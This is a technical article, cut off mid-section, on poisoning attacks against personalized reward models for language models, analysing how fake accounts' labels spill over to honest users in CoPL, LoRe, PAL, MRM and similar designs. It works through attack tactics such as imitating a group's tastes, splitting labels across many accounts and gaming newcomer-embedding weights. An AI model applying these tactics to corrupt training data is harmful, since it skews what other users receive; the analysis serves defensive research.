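# Poisoning attacks that spread between users of personalized reward models

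## Reward models, personalization and poisoning

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to shape what a language model writes. A personalized reward model takes account of the user as well as the answer, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. Few users supply enough judgments to train such a model alone, so it also learns from other users' judgments. An attacker who controls a batch of accounts can therefore submit false judgments to change how the model scores answers for other users. This is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

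### From preference labels to a reward

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each of which records one person's judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the labels for the most popular language models. Chat applications also collect labels from ordinary users by showing them two replies side by side and asking them to choose one. A label only compares the two answers, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

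To turn such choices into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a reward $r$ and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference in rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer *a* has a reward of 2 and answer *b* a reward of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 labels in 100 will favour *a*. Rewards of 101 and 100 give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

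The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. In Lambert's derivation, each label adds a loss of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example above, a user who picks *a* adds a loss of 0.31, and a user who picks *b* adds 1.31. The slope of this loss determines how strongly a label shifts the rewards. Its size equals the probability the model gave to the option the user rejected, which is 0.73 when the user picks *b* and 0.27 when the user picks *a*. Labels that were improbable under the model therefore shift the rewards most, and an attacker who wants to overturn a common preference submits such labels by design.

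Developers can then use the scores to steer a language model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, and training shifts it towards those with high rewards while penalizing drift from its starting point (Lambert writes the objective as expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of that drift). In rejection sampling, the developer generates many answers and fine-tunes the model on those with the highest scores. Best-of-N sampling involves no fine-tuning. The system drafts N answers to a user's question and shows the one with the highest score. Methods like this suit personalization because one language model can serve everybody while the scores differ from user to user. In all of these methods, errors in the reward affect the answers.

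### Why one reward for everyone fails

Most reward models pool all labels and learn one score per answer, which is efficient when people agree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what happens when they disagree, using a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users without the one they want, or it can alternate between the two, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can give each user the answer they prefer.

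Conflicting labels from different users cancel out in a shared reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one. The shared model ends up scoring the two replies about equally, which suits neither user.

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, tested a single reward model on 10,000 simulated users, half of whom put helpfulness first and half honesty. The model predicted 74.5% of choices correctly on pairs where the two groups agreed, but only 49.9%, no better than chance, on pairs where they disagreed. Its overall accuracy was 61.8%, close to that of the personalized models in the same comparison, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily have missed the failure on pairs where the groups disagreed.

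### Why a model for each user fails too

Individual users provide too little data for the obvious remedy, which is to train a separate reward model for each of them. A reward model usually needs thousands of labels (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*), but a user can be expected to give only ten or twenty.

In the experiments in *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a frozen language model converts each answer into 4,096 numbers. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, so there are 4,096 weights to estimate. Ten labels give information about at most ten directions in the space of weights and leave the rest undetermined.

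Shenfeld and colleagues assume instead that tastes vary along a few dimensions, such as formal against informal or concise against elaborate. Their method learns a small set of base reward functions from all users' labels and gives each user only a weight for each function. In their tests, the benefit levelled off beyond six functions, and ten or twenty labels can plausibly determine six weights. A separate model per user needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well. Most of this evidence comes from language models simulating users, because real datasets seldom have several people labelling the same pair. Personalization also did well in a small human trial, where 28 volunteers, after 15 comparisons each, preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

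There is also a theoretical reason to want many users rather than many labels from each. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's loss on its training labels and its loss on the whole population. With *m* raters who give *n* labels each, and *m* large, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where *W* is the variation in loss within a typical rater's labels and *B* the variation between raters. More labels per rater reduce only the *W* term. Even an infinite number of them from a fixed group leaves an error that only new raters can remove, and for a fixed budget of labels the bound is lowest when every label comes from a fresh draw of a rater. The theorem assumes that those raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve. A hundred accounts in one person's hands violate the assumption, and yet in the data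 they look like the broad, thin participation that the theorem recommends.

### How models borrow from other users

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from those of people with similar records. Film recommendation is a familiar example. If two subscribers have enjoyed the same dozen films and one of them then enjoys a thirteenth, the service suggests it to the other. It can do this from the overlap in their histories, without a theory of what the two have in common.

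Modern versions store each person's tastes as a user embedding, a list of numbers that the system learns from behaviour. No one assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. Users with similar tastes should end up with similar lists. In the simplest systems, each film also has a list, and the system predicts how much a user will like a film by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

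The same information can also be stored as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). A preference graph is bipartite, meaning that it has two kinds of node, here users and answers, and links only between unlike kinds. A positive link joins a user to an answer they preferred, and a negative link joins them to one they rejected. A graph neural network then computes the embeddings by message passing. In each round, every node updates its list of numbers using its neighbours' lists. After one round, a user's embedding reflects the answers they judged, and after two it also reflects the other users who judged those answers.

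CoPL, the graph-based model that Choi and colleagues propose, relies mostly on indirect links between users when labels are scarce. In one of their set-ups, each of the 10,000 users labels 8 pairs out of a pool of 25,993. Any two users have only about a 1 in 400 chance of having labelled the same pair, so comparing their records directly would be nearly useless. But each pair has about three labellers, so a typical user shares a pair with about 25 others, each of whom shares pairs with another 25 or so. In a harder version with four groups of users and 16 labels per user, CoPL reached 62.6% accuracy. When Choi and colleagues replaced the graph-derived embeddings with ones learned directly for each user, accuracy fell to 56.8%, barely above the 56.2% achieved with a single reward model for everyone.

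LoRe and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues use a shared basis instead of a graph. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes this basis as a set of reward directions common to all users, who differ only in how much weight they give to each.

Personalization brings smaller and less consistent gains with real people than simulations suggest. Xu and colleagues compared methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors judge chatbots' replies. For users not included in training, a single Bradley-Terry reward was right 78.1% of the time, LoRe 78.4%, and their own method, which also learns from unlabelled answers, 81.0%. On human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 labelled examples for each training user, the corresponding figures were 64.3%, 68.4% and 70.1%. An operator deciding whether to pool across users would therefore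 be weighing a gain of 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points, on these two datasets, against any risk from pooling.

### What counts as poisoning

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack during training in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how attackers could use fake accounts, compromised accounts or bribed annotators to poison preference data and so promote or demote a chosen kind of answer. Defenders have to distinguish poisoning from several other things that produce similar labels or outputs.

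Honest noise is the least harmful kind of label noise. It arises when people misclick or choose arbitrarily between two very similar replies. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this. At a reward difference of 1, it predicts that 27 labels in 100 will favor the lower-reward reply. These errors largely average out as labels accumulate if they are independent, but an attacker's labels all lean in one direction, so adding more of them increases the bias.

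Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from an attack, because personalized models are meant to capture disagreement. Wu and colleagues observe that preferences have no gold standard, and that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, because a suspicious label may just be an unusual opinion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when annotators differ in type, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of types, and that identification requires rankings of three or more answers. Knowing which labels came from the same account presumably helps, but ten labels provide little evidence. A single label is rarely enough to show poisoning, so the evidence has to come from patterns across labels and accounts. A rule that removes unusual patterns will also remove some genuine minority preferences.

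A real user with one account may also misreport on purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled Bradley-Terry learning can act as a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against each other, and can reward strategic answers when preferences differ. Someone who mildly prefers short replies might vote against every long one, good or bad, to pull the shared reward further toward short replies. These false labels spread through the model just as an attacker's would, but they come from only one person, who wants better answers for themselves. The distinction is less clear when many real people coordinate, and a defense that looks only for fake identities will miss them.

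Finally, some attacks alter an input to a finished model, rather than its training data, to make it give a wrong output. NIST calls this evasion. For example, an attacker might word an answer so that it scores higher than it deserves. Evasion leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas poisoning changes the model itself and so harms people who never see anything the attacker wrote. Personalization blurs this distinction a little, because users keep supplying labels after the main training run. In the design of Barreto and colleagues, the shared features are frozen by then, and a new user's labels set only that user's own weights. False labels at that stage harm no one else unless the operator later retrains the shared part on them.

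### A hundred accounts

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 honest users who have each given eight labels. An attacker wants other users' assistants to favour travel answers that recommend a particular booking site, so they open 100 accounts and give eight labels from each. The attacker then holds about 1% of both the accounts and the labels.

Suppose 1,500 of the honest labels compare an answer that promotes the site with one that does not, and 65% of those favour the plain answer. If the attacker can choose what to label, all 800 false labels can go to this comparison. The plain answer's share then drops to 42%, and a single reward model fitted to those labels for all users ranks the promotional answer higher. If the operator assigns pairs at random, only about 15 of the 800 false labels will go to this comparison, and the share falls only to 64%. Applications that collect labels during everyday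 use, on whatever the user has asked about, are closer to the case where the attacker chooses.

With a separate model for each user, the hundred accounts would corrupt a hundred models that nobody else uses. A personalized model with pooling falls somewhere between these extremes, but it is not obvious where. Personalization might confine the false labels to a cluster of accounts that resemble only each other. Or the attacker might copy the ordinary tastes of some group of users, so that the false accounts are placed near them in the graph or the shared basis, and change that group's predicted preferences much more than 1% of the labels would suggest. Spillover is the change in an honest user's predicted preferences that other accounts' labels cause. The operator needs to know how large it can get, which users it affects, and how to limit it without preventing the sharing between honest users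 that makes ten labels enough.

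## How one user's labels change another user's reward

A false label affects honest users through the parts of the model they share with the account that submitted it. CoPL, the graph-based model of Choi and colleagues, has several shared parts because it learns in two stages. A graph neural network first turns everyone's labels into user embeddings, and a language model then learns to score answers using those embeddings. False labels also spread in models without a graph, though users share less of those models.

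### Links in the preference graph

Each label adds one positive and one negative link to CoPL's preference graph. Every user and every answer starts with a random embedding of 512 numbers. In each round of message passing, user $u$ receives a message from the answers they preferred:

$$m_u^{+} = \sum_{r\in N_u^{+}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u^{+}|\,|N_r^{+}|}}\Big(W_1 e_r + W_2 (e_r \odot e_u)\Big)$$

Here $N_u^{+}$ is the set of answers that $u$ preferred, $N_r^{+}$ is the set of users who preferred answer $r$, and $e_u$ and $e_r$ are the current embeddings. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The fraction is a normalization, which gives a link less weight when the user or the answer has many other links. Training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, which are the same for every user. Rejected answers contribute a message $m_u^{-}$ of the same form, with matrices of its own. The new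 embedding combines both messages with the old embedding:

$$e_u \leftarrow \psi\big(W_{\text{self}}\,e_u + m_u^{+} + m_u^{-}\big)$$

The function ψ leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The model updates answer embeddings in the same way, so a fake account's embedding takes two rounds to reach an honest user who preferred the same answer.

CoPL runs four rounds, so information can travel across four links. If a hundred fake accounts joined the earlier set-up of 10,000 honest users with eight labels each, and each fake account labeled eight randomly assigned pairs, about 22% of the honest users would share a pair with at least one fake account. More than 99% would be within four links of one, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair. Most of these connections are weak, so this figure is an upper limit on the share of users who could be affected and doesn't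 measure how much each would be affected.

False labels also act through training. After the last round, the score of answer $r$ for user $u$ is the inner product $s_{u,r} = e_u^\top e_r$, and training minimizes

$$L = \sum_u \sum_{(a\succ b)\in D_u} -\log\sigma(s_{u,a}-s_{u,b}) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $D_u$ is the set of $u$'s labels and the last term penalizes large parameters. Those parameters, θ, include the shared matrices and the starting embedding of every answer. To see what one label does, leave message passing aside and take a single training step of size η on a fake account $f$'s label that $a$ is better than $b$. If the model had given that choice probability $p$, the step adds $\eta(1-p)e_f$ to the embedding of $a$. For an honest user $v$, the score of $a$ changes by

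$$\eta\,(1-p)\;e_v^\top e_f$$

The inner product is large when the two users have similar embeddings, near zero when their tastes are unrelated, and negative when their tastes are opposed. A fake account therefore has the most influence over the users it resembles, so an attacker has a reason to copy a group's ordinary tastes before promoting the target answer.

The connections that carry the attack also produce CoPL's advantage. The four-group version of the test by Choi and colleagues adds users who put instruction following or truthfulness first. These are the accuracies for users in the training set, on pairs outside the labelled pool, with a language model of two billion parameters:

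| Model | Two groups, 8 labels each | Four groups, 16 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 61.82% | 56.15% |
| CoPL without graph embeddings | 62.09% | 56.75% |
| CoPL | 63.81% | 62.57% |
| Separate reward for each true group | 64.53% | 61.52% |

With four groups, removing the graph embeddings eliminates 5.8 of the 6.4 percentage points that CoPL gains over the single reward. An operator who cut the links between users to stop an attack would therefore lose nearly all the benefit of personalizing. With two groups, the loss is 1.7 of 2.0 points.

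The separate rewards in the last row used each user's true group and labels for the whole pool, yet their accuracy was no better than about 65%. Choi and colleagues attribute this limit to the small language model. The graph network alone predicted 90% of unlabelled choices correctly in the four-group version, but it can only score answers that are already in the graph. Anyone measuring an attack on such a system should therefore do so at both stages, because a large change in the graph network's predictions may produce a much smaller change in the language model's scores. Choi and colleagues also tested a variant in which they trained the language model on labels that the graph network had predicted for every user and pair. Accuracy fell slightly, to 62.26% with four groups. In a poisoned system, this variant would instead turn the graph network's errors into thousands of false labels under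 honest users' names.

Real users would probably benefit less from the graph than these simulated ones, but the links through which false labels travel would remain.

### Splitting labels between accounts

The normalization in CoPL's messages has the side effect of favouring attackers with many accounts, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a victim has positive links to eight answers, and each answer has four positive links: one to the victim, two to other honest users and one to a fake account. The calculation keeps only the positive links, replaces the learned matrices with the identity, drops the product term and the function ψ, and runs for two rounds.

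If one fake account holds all eight fake links, each step between a user and an answer has weight $1/\sqrt{8\times4}$. A path from the fake account to the victim takes two steps, and there are eight such paths, so the fake account's starting embedding enters the victim's with coefficient

$$8\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\times4}}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\times4}}=\frac{8}{4\times 8}=0.25$$

Now let the attacker divide the same eight links between four accounts. Each account has only two links, so the step from account to answer has the larger weight $1/\sqrt{2\times4}$. The total becomes

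$$8\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\times4}}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\times4}}=\frac{8}{4\times 4}=0.50$$

In general, spreading a fixed number of labels over $s$ accounts multiplies the coefficient by $\sqrt{s}$. The victim's own embedding returns with coefficient 0.25, and the other honest users contribute 0.50 if each of their links belongs to a different person with eight positive links. The attacker's share of the total therefore rises as follows:

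| Fake accounts | Links per account | Fake coefficient | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 32% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 49% |

The attacker holds one in four links throughout. If each answer instead took a plain average of its users' embeddings, and each user took a plain average of their answers' embeddings, the coefficient would stay at 0.25 for any number of accounts.

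These eight links only bring the accounts close to the victim. To do harm, the accounts must also prefer the answer that the attacker wants to promote. That answer's embedding then contains the same fake component as the victim's, which raises the inner product of the two. The extra links require more labels and dilute the others. Four accounts, each with two imitating links and one promoting link, have a coefficient of 0.41, still about twice the 0.20 of one account with the same 12 labels.

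The result depends most on the assumption that the fake accounts' embeddings point the same way. If the four embeddings were at right angles to one another, each would contribute 0.125 and their combined length would be $\sqrt{4}\times0.125=0.25$, the same as for one account. CoPL starts from random embeddings, which are nearly at right angles in 512 dimensions. Training would tend to align accounts that label the same answers, but in the example each account imitates the victim on different answers, and all four share only the promoted one. Training could also shrink or enlarge the effect by adjusting the matrices. The calculation gives a reason to test many accounts with few labels each as well as a few active ones, but experiments on poisoned graph networks are needed to measure the damage.

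The attacker in this example also knows which answers the victim preferred. An attacker without that knowledge can instead choose answers that most people like. Those answers have more links, though, and a fake link to an answer with forty positive links has a tenth of the weight of a fake link in the example.

### What a newcomer inherits

People who join after training have no embedding, and Choi and colleagues build one without retraining anything. They look for existing users who share at least one preferred answer with the newcomer, and they average those users' embeddings:

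$$e_{\text{new}}=\sum_u \omega_u e_u,\qquad \omega_u \propto \exp(\gamma_u/0.07),\qquad \gamma_u=\sum_{(a\succ b)\in D_{\text{new}}}\log\sigma(s_{u,a}-s_{u,b})$$

The weight $\gamma_u$ measures how well the model's predictions for user $u$ match the newcomer's labels. In the four-group test, weighting by $\gamma_u$ gave 61.62% accuracy on 100 new users, compared with 59.91% for an unweighted average and 59.24% for an embedding fitted directly to each newcomer's labels.

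The small constant 0.07 makes the weights very sensitive to the quality of the match. Suppose a newcomer gives eight labels and has 20 honest neighbours. For each neighbour, the model gives each of the newcomer's choices a probability of 0.90. If a fake account is added for which that probability is 0.92, its $\gamma$ is only 0.18 higher, but dividing by 0.07 and exponentiating gives it 12 times the weight of an honest neighbour. The fake account would supply about 38% of the newcomer's embedding.

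An attacker can prepare such accounts before the victim joins. A fake account must share one preferred answer with the victim, but it need not have labelled any of the victim's other pairs, because the match uses the model's predictions for the account rather than its actual labels. An account that imitates a common set of tastes will match many new users at once. The attacker can then use a few of its labels to promote the target answer, which may be on a subject that none of the victim's eight labels cover.

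Accounts with many links may work better against newcomers than accounts with few. In the linear simplification, an account's message grows with the square root of its number of links, and a longer embedding produces larger score differences. When those differences have the right sign, $\gamma$ moves closer to its maximum of zero. An attacker might therefore use many accounts with few links against existing users and a few accounts with many links against newcomers, and a test that tries only one of these strategies could miss the worse attack. Extending the search from two links to four made no significant difference to accuracy, so an operator loses little accuracy by keeping the neighbourhood small.

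### How labels move a shared basis

In a shared-basis model, two users can affect each other without any chain of links between them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start with a frozen language model that converts a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into an embedding $e(x,y)$ of 4,096 numbers. User $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

Each column of the matrix $V$ is one reward direction, and all users share $V$. The vector $w_u$ holds user $u$'s weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1.

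Suppose $u$ prefers answer $y^+$ to $y^-$. Write $\Delta=e(x,y^+)-e(x,y^-)$ for the difference between the embeddings and $z=\Delta^\top V w_u$ for the difference between the rewards. The label's loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Its slope with respect to $z$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, and the slope of $z$ with respect to $V$ is $\Delta w_u^\top$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial V}\big[-\log\sigma(z)\big]=-(1-\sigma(z))\,\Delta\,w_u^\top$$

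The first factor is never zero, and neither is $w_u$, since its entries add up to 1. Every label from every user therefore moves $V$, unless the two answers have identical embeddings. After a training step of size η, the reward difference that another user $v$ assigns to a different pair, with embedding difference $\Delta'$, changes by

$$\eta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,(\Delta^\top\Delta')\,(w_u^\top w_v)$$

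The spillover from one label depends on how improbable the label was, how similar the two comparisons are, and how much the two users' weights overlap. A label about one travel answer will affect the reward for other travel answers with similar embeddings, including answers that nobody has labelled.

In LoRe no weight is negative, so the overlap $w_u^\top w_v$ cannot be either. A false label in favour of promotional answers therefore raises other users' rewards for similar answers or leaves them unchanged. The models of Barreto and colleagues and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* allow negative weights, so the same label can reduce the reward of users whose tastes oppose the fake account's. This makes it harder to promote one answer to everybody. The formula holds all the weights fixed, but in full training honest users' weights would readjust and could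 cancel part of the change.

The number of accounts matters more in LoRe than the number of labels. LoRe divides each user's total loss by that user's number of labels before adding up the users, so an account with one label has as much total weight as an account with fifty. In the earlier example, 10,000 honest users have eight labels each and an attacker has 800 labels. If the attacker spreads those labels over 100 accounts, they carry 1% of the weight in the training objective. Over 800 accounts, they carry 7.4%, though they are still only 1% of all labels. CoPL and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* add up the loss over labels directly, so using more accounts doesn't give the same labels more weight. A minimum number of labels per account also limits the attacker's advantage. Bose and colleagues dropped annotators with fewer than 50 labels from one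 of their LoRe datasets, apparently to have enough data on each, but such a rule also forces an attacker to supply more labels for each account.

### Why new weights cannot repair a distorted basis

LoRe keeps the basis $V$ fixed for a new user and fits only $w$ to their labels, so it can personalize the reward only by combining the existing columns of $V$.

Let the unit vector $q$ be the direction in embedding space that separates answers promoting the booking site from answers that do not. The newcomer's reward for promotion is $q^\top V w$, a weighted average of the columns' components along $q$. Suppose poisoning has left three columns with components of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. This reward then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, whatever labels the newcomer gives. A newcomer who dislikes the promotion can lower the reward for it to 0.2 by putting all their weight on the first column, but then they cannot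 adjust the weights to fit their other tastes.

Negative weights would allow the newcomer to bring the total to zero. Doing so imposes one condition on the weights, which removes one of the few dimensions in which the newcomer can differ from others. It also requires labels that reveal the problem, and ten labels about recipes and homework give no evidence about booking sites. If the poisoning has removed a direction that the newcomer needs, no weights of either sign can restore it. In the model of Barreto and colleagues, fitting the weights is a convex problem, so a standard method will reliably find the best weights for the features supplied, but this does not guarantee that the features themselves are good.

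A bug in LoRe's released code shows that one consistent artefact can determine every column of a basis. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the code stored each preferred answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. Every column converged on the single direction that separated the two formats. Held-out accuracy can be high despite such an artefact if the held-out pairs also contain it. Here it was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% after the bug was corrected. An attacker with 1% of the labels could not do this much, since the bug affected every pair.

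The error also affects how far LoRe's published results can be trusted. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. They reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a single reward. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) later measured 63.0% for LoRe and 64.4% for the single reward.

On real data, users' predictions may depend almost entirely on the shared part of the model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero changed accuracy on Community Alignment, a large survey of preferences in five countries, by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users with five labels, fitting a deviation made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the population average.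 The method did recover personal tastes that the researchers had planted in the data, so it can find strong ones, but it could have missed tastes that were weaker or encoded differently. If these results are typical, personalization offers little protection against false labels, because every account contributes to the direction that determines nearly everyone's predictions.

### Shared weights and expert routing

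CoPL's second stage creates further connections, inside the language model. The original weights stay frozen, and training adds low-rank adapters, which are products of two thin matrices that adjust the model at little cost. One adapter serves all users. Eight others serve as experts, and in each layer a small gating network uses the user's embedding to select one of them. The change to a layer's weights for user $u$ is

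$$\Delta W_u = A_sB_s + g_i A_iB_i$$

where $A_sB_s$ is the common adapter, $i$ is the selected expert and $g_i$, between 0 and 1, is the strength that the gating network assigns to it.

A fake account's labels train both the common adapter, which affects everyone, and the experts that the gating network selects for that account. Choi and colleagues found that users with the same preferences tended to go to the same expert. An account that imitates a group would therefore help train that group's expert, even if it shared no answers with the group's members. Some experts remained unused because nothing in the training encouraged even use of the experts. When fewer experts are active, each one serves more users, so a corrupted expert can harm more people.

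The gating network is also the only place where a user's embedding enters the language model. A small shift in the embedding usually changes $g_i$ only a little, but for a user near the boundary between two experts it can replace one expert with the other. Spillover could therefore have almost no effect on most users but completely change the reward for a few, and an average over all users would hide those cases.

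Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, divide the adapter itself between the population and the individual. User $u$'s adjustment is $BW_u$, where everyone shares $B$ and only $u$ uses $W_u$. The derivation for LoRe carries over with matrices in place of vectors. If $G_u$ is the slope of a label's loss with respect to $u$'s full weights, a training step on $B$ changes user $v$'s weights by

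$$-\eta\,G_u W_u^\top W_v$$

so the overlap between the two users' private matrices again determines the spillover. Liu and colleagues prove that sharing $B$ reduces the number of labels needed, with a remaining error that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are. On human judgments of Reddit summaries, their method reached 74.65% accuracy with an eight-billion-parameter model, against 73.25% for the best competing method. This is a modest gain for a component that every account can alter.

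### Encoders, prototypes and starting points

Some models use a shared network to infer a user's preferences. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder that converts a user's labels into a probability distribution over a hidden vector $z$, and a decoder that scores answers given $z$. The encoder calculates each user's $z$ from that user's labels alone, but both networks are trained on everyone's labels. A fake account that uses some of its labels to copy ordinary tastes will receive a $z$ close to that of the people it copies, and its remaining labels will train the decoder to favour the target answer for values of $z$ in that region. Honest users whose own labels place them there will get the altered reward.

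The encoder can also fail to separate users at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that when each user gives few labels, the hidden vector tends to lose its information, a failure called posterior collapse. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found that the model of Poddar and colleagues was right 50.3% of the time on pairs where two groups disagreed. A collapsed model in effect applies a single reward to everybody, so false labels affect all users alike.

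Several designs rely on data from the whole population when they have little data about a user. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each user by an ideal point and assumes the user prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. This point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, and the average of all existing users can serve as the default for a new user without labels. A hundred fake accounts among 10,100 can shift the weights in that default by at most about one percentage point. The fake accounts' labels can have a larger effect by moving the prototypes or the shared mapping that determines which answers count as close. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) modifies the encoder approach so that a user's hidden vector $z$ influences the reward less when it contains a weak signal. This presumably protects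 users with weak signals from errors in their own $z$ but makes them more dependent on the shared part of the decoder.

Cai and colleagues train the fallback explicitly. Their model, MRM, learns base reward functions and a set of starting weights. Each user's weights begin at these values and move a step or so in response to that user's labels. Training optimizes the starting weights to work well after that step, so the labels of all training users determine the weights each new user starts with.

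| Model | Shared by all users | Specific to one user |
|---|---|---|
| CoPL | Message-passing matrices, answer embeddings, gating network, adapters | User embedding |
| LoRe | Reward directions | Weights |
| Variational encoder | Encoder and decoder | Distribution over a hidden vector |
| PAL | Mapping and prototypes | Weights over prototypes |
| Shared low-rank adapter | Starting weights and matrix $B$ | Matrix $W_u$ |
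| MRM | Base reward functions and starting weights | Adapted weights |
| Variational reward factorization | Encoder, preference bases, base reward functions | Distribution over tastes, which determines the weights |

The training objectives also differ in which accounts they favour. Variational reward factorization reduces the influence of labels from users whose tastes it is uncertain about. If a user's weight is split equally between two base functions that rate a pair at +3 and −1, the average difference is 1, but the loss shrinks it to 0.62 because the functions disagree. There is no reduction for a user whose whole weight is on one function. The method improves accuracy, but its uncertainty measure does not detect dishonest labels. Fake accounts that follow one script are likely to have concentrated weights, in which case their labels would count in full while those of people with mixed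 tastes would count less.

Cai and colleagues designed MRM to give more weight to users whose labels it still predicts badly after adapting to them, so that it also works for people with unusual preferences. With their settings, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. A fake account can stay hard to predict by giving labels that contradict one another, and at these losses it would have 2.7 times the weight of an honest user who is easy to predict. In their tests on PRISM, removing this weighting lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users by 0.4 to 0.7 points. An operator who expects fake accounts could reasonably decide that this gain is too small to justify the extra influence the weighting gives them.

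## Describing the attacker: fake profiles, goals, knowledge and budget

How far a false label spreads depends partly on the account's other labels, because those determine which honest users the account resembles. Research on shilling (poisoning a recommender system with fake user profiles) has produced a detailed vocabulary for such accounts, and much of it also applies to personalized reward models. But several standard attacks depend on star ratings, and change or disappear when users choose between two answers instead.

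### Origins of the shilling taxonomy

Shilling has been an active research topic since 2002, according to *Robust Collaborative Recommendation* (Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley, 2011). *Collaborative recommendation* (O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues, 2004) analysed systems that predict a person's ratings from those of the most similar users, and distinguished attacks that promote an item from attacks that suppress it. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) then studied two simple methods of building fake profiles and listed properties for comparing attacks, including intent, victims, required knowledge and cost. Lam and Riedl had commercial fraud in mind. Sony Pictures had admitted in 2001 that it promoted films with quotations from critics who did not exist. Bamshad Mobasher, Robin Burke and colleagues at DePaul University in Chicago developed several of the other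 standard attacks over the next few years.

Researchers designed these attacks in the laboratory. Seminario notes that nobody had studied attacks on recommender systems "in the wild", so earlier work relied on invented models of malicious users. The taxonomy therefore describes possible attacks but is a weaker guide to which ones are common.

### The parts of a fake profile

*Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) divides a fake profile into four parts. The target item is the one the attacker wants recommended more or less often. The attacker adds selected items for a specific purpose, usually because the intended victims like them. Filler items, often drawn at random, complete the profile. All remaining items stay unrated.

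Williams illustrates this with a reader, Alice, who uses a book recommender. The reader most similar to her gave one book 2 out of 5, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike it. An attacker, Eve, then adds three fake profiles with ratings of other books similar to Alice's and a 5 for this one. One matches Alice's pattern of ratings perfectly and becomes her nearest neighbour, so the prediction rises from 2 to 5.

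An account that gives preference labels can be divided into the same parts. If it gives eight labels, two might favour the booking site in the earlier example, four might copy the tastes of the people the attacker wants to reach, and two might be ordinary choices on unrelated pairs.

The target is different, though, because a film stays in the catalogue, while an assistant usually writes a new answer to each question. The attacker therefore gains little by raising the reward of one stored answer. The model has to learn to give higher rewards to answers with a certain feature, such as a mention of the booking site, so the target labels should cover several pairs that differ in this feature and little else.

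### Push, nuke and disrupt

Lam and Riedl list three goals. A push attack makes the system recommend an item more often, and a nuke attack makes it recommend the item less often. A disruption attack lowers the quality of all recommendations so that users stop trusting the system, which might benefit a competitor.

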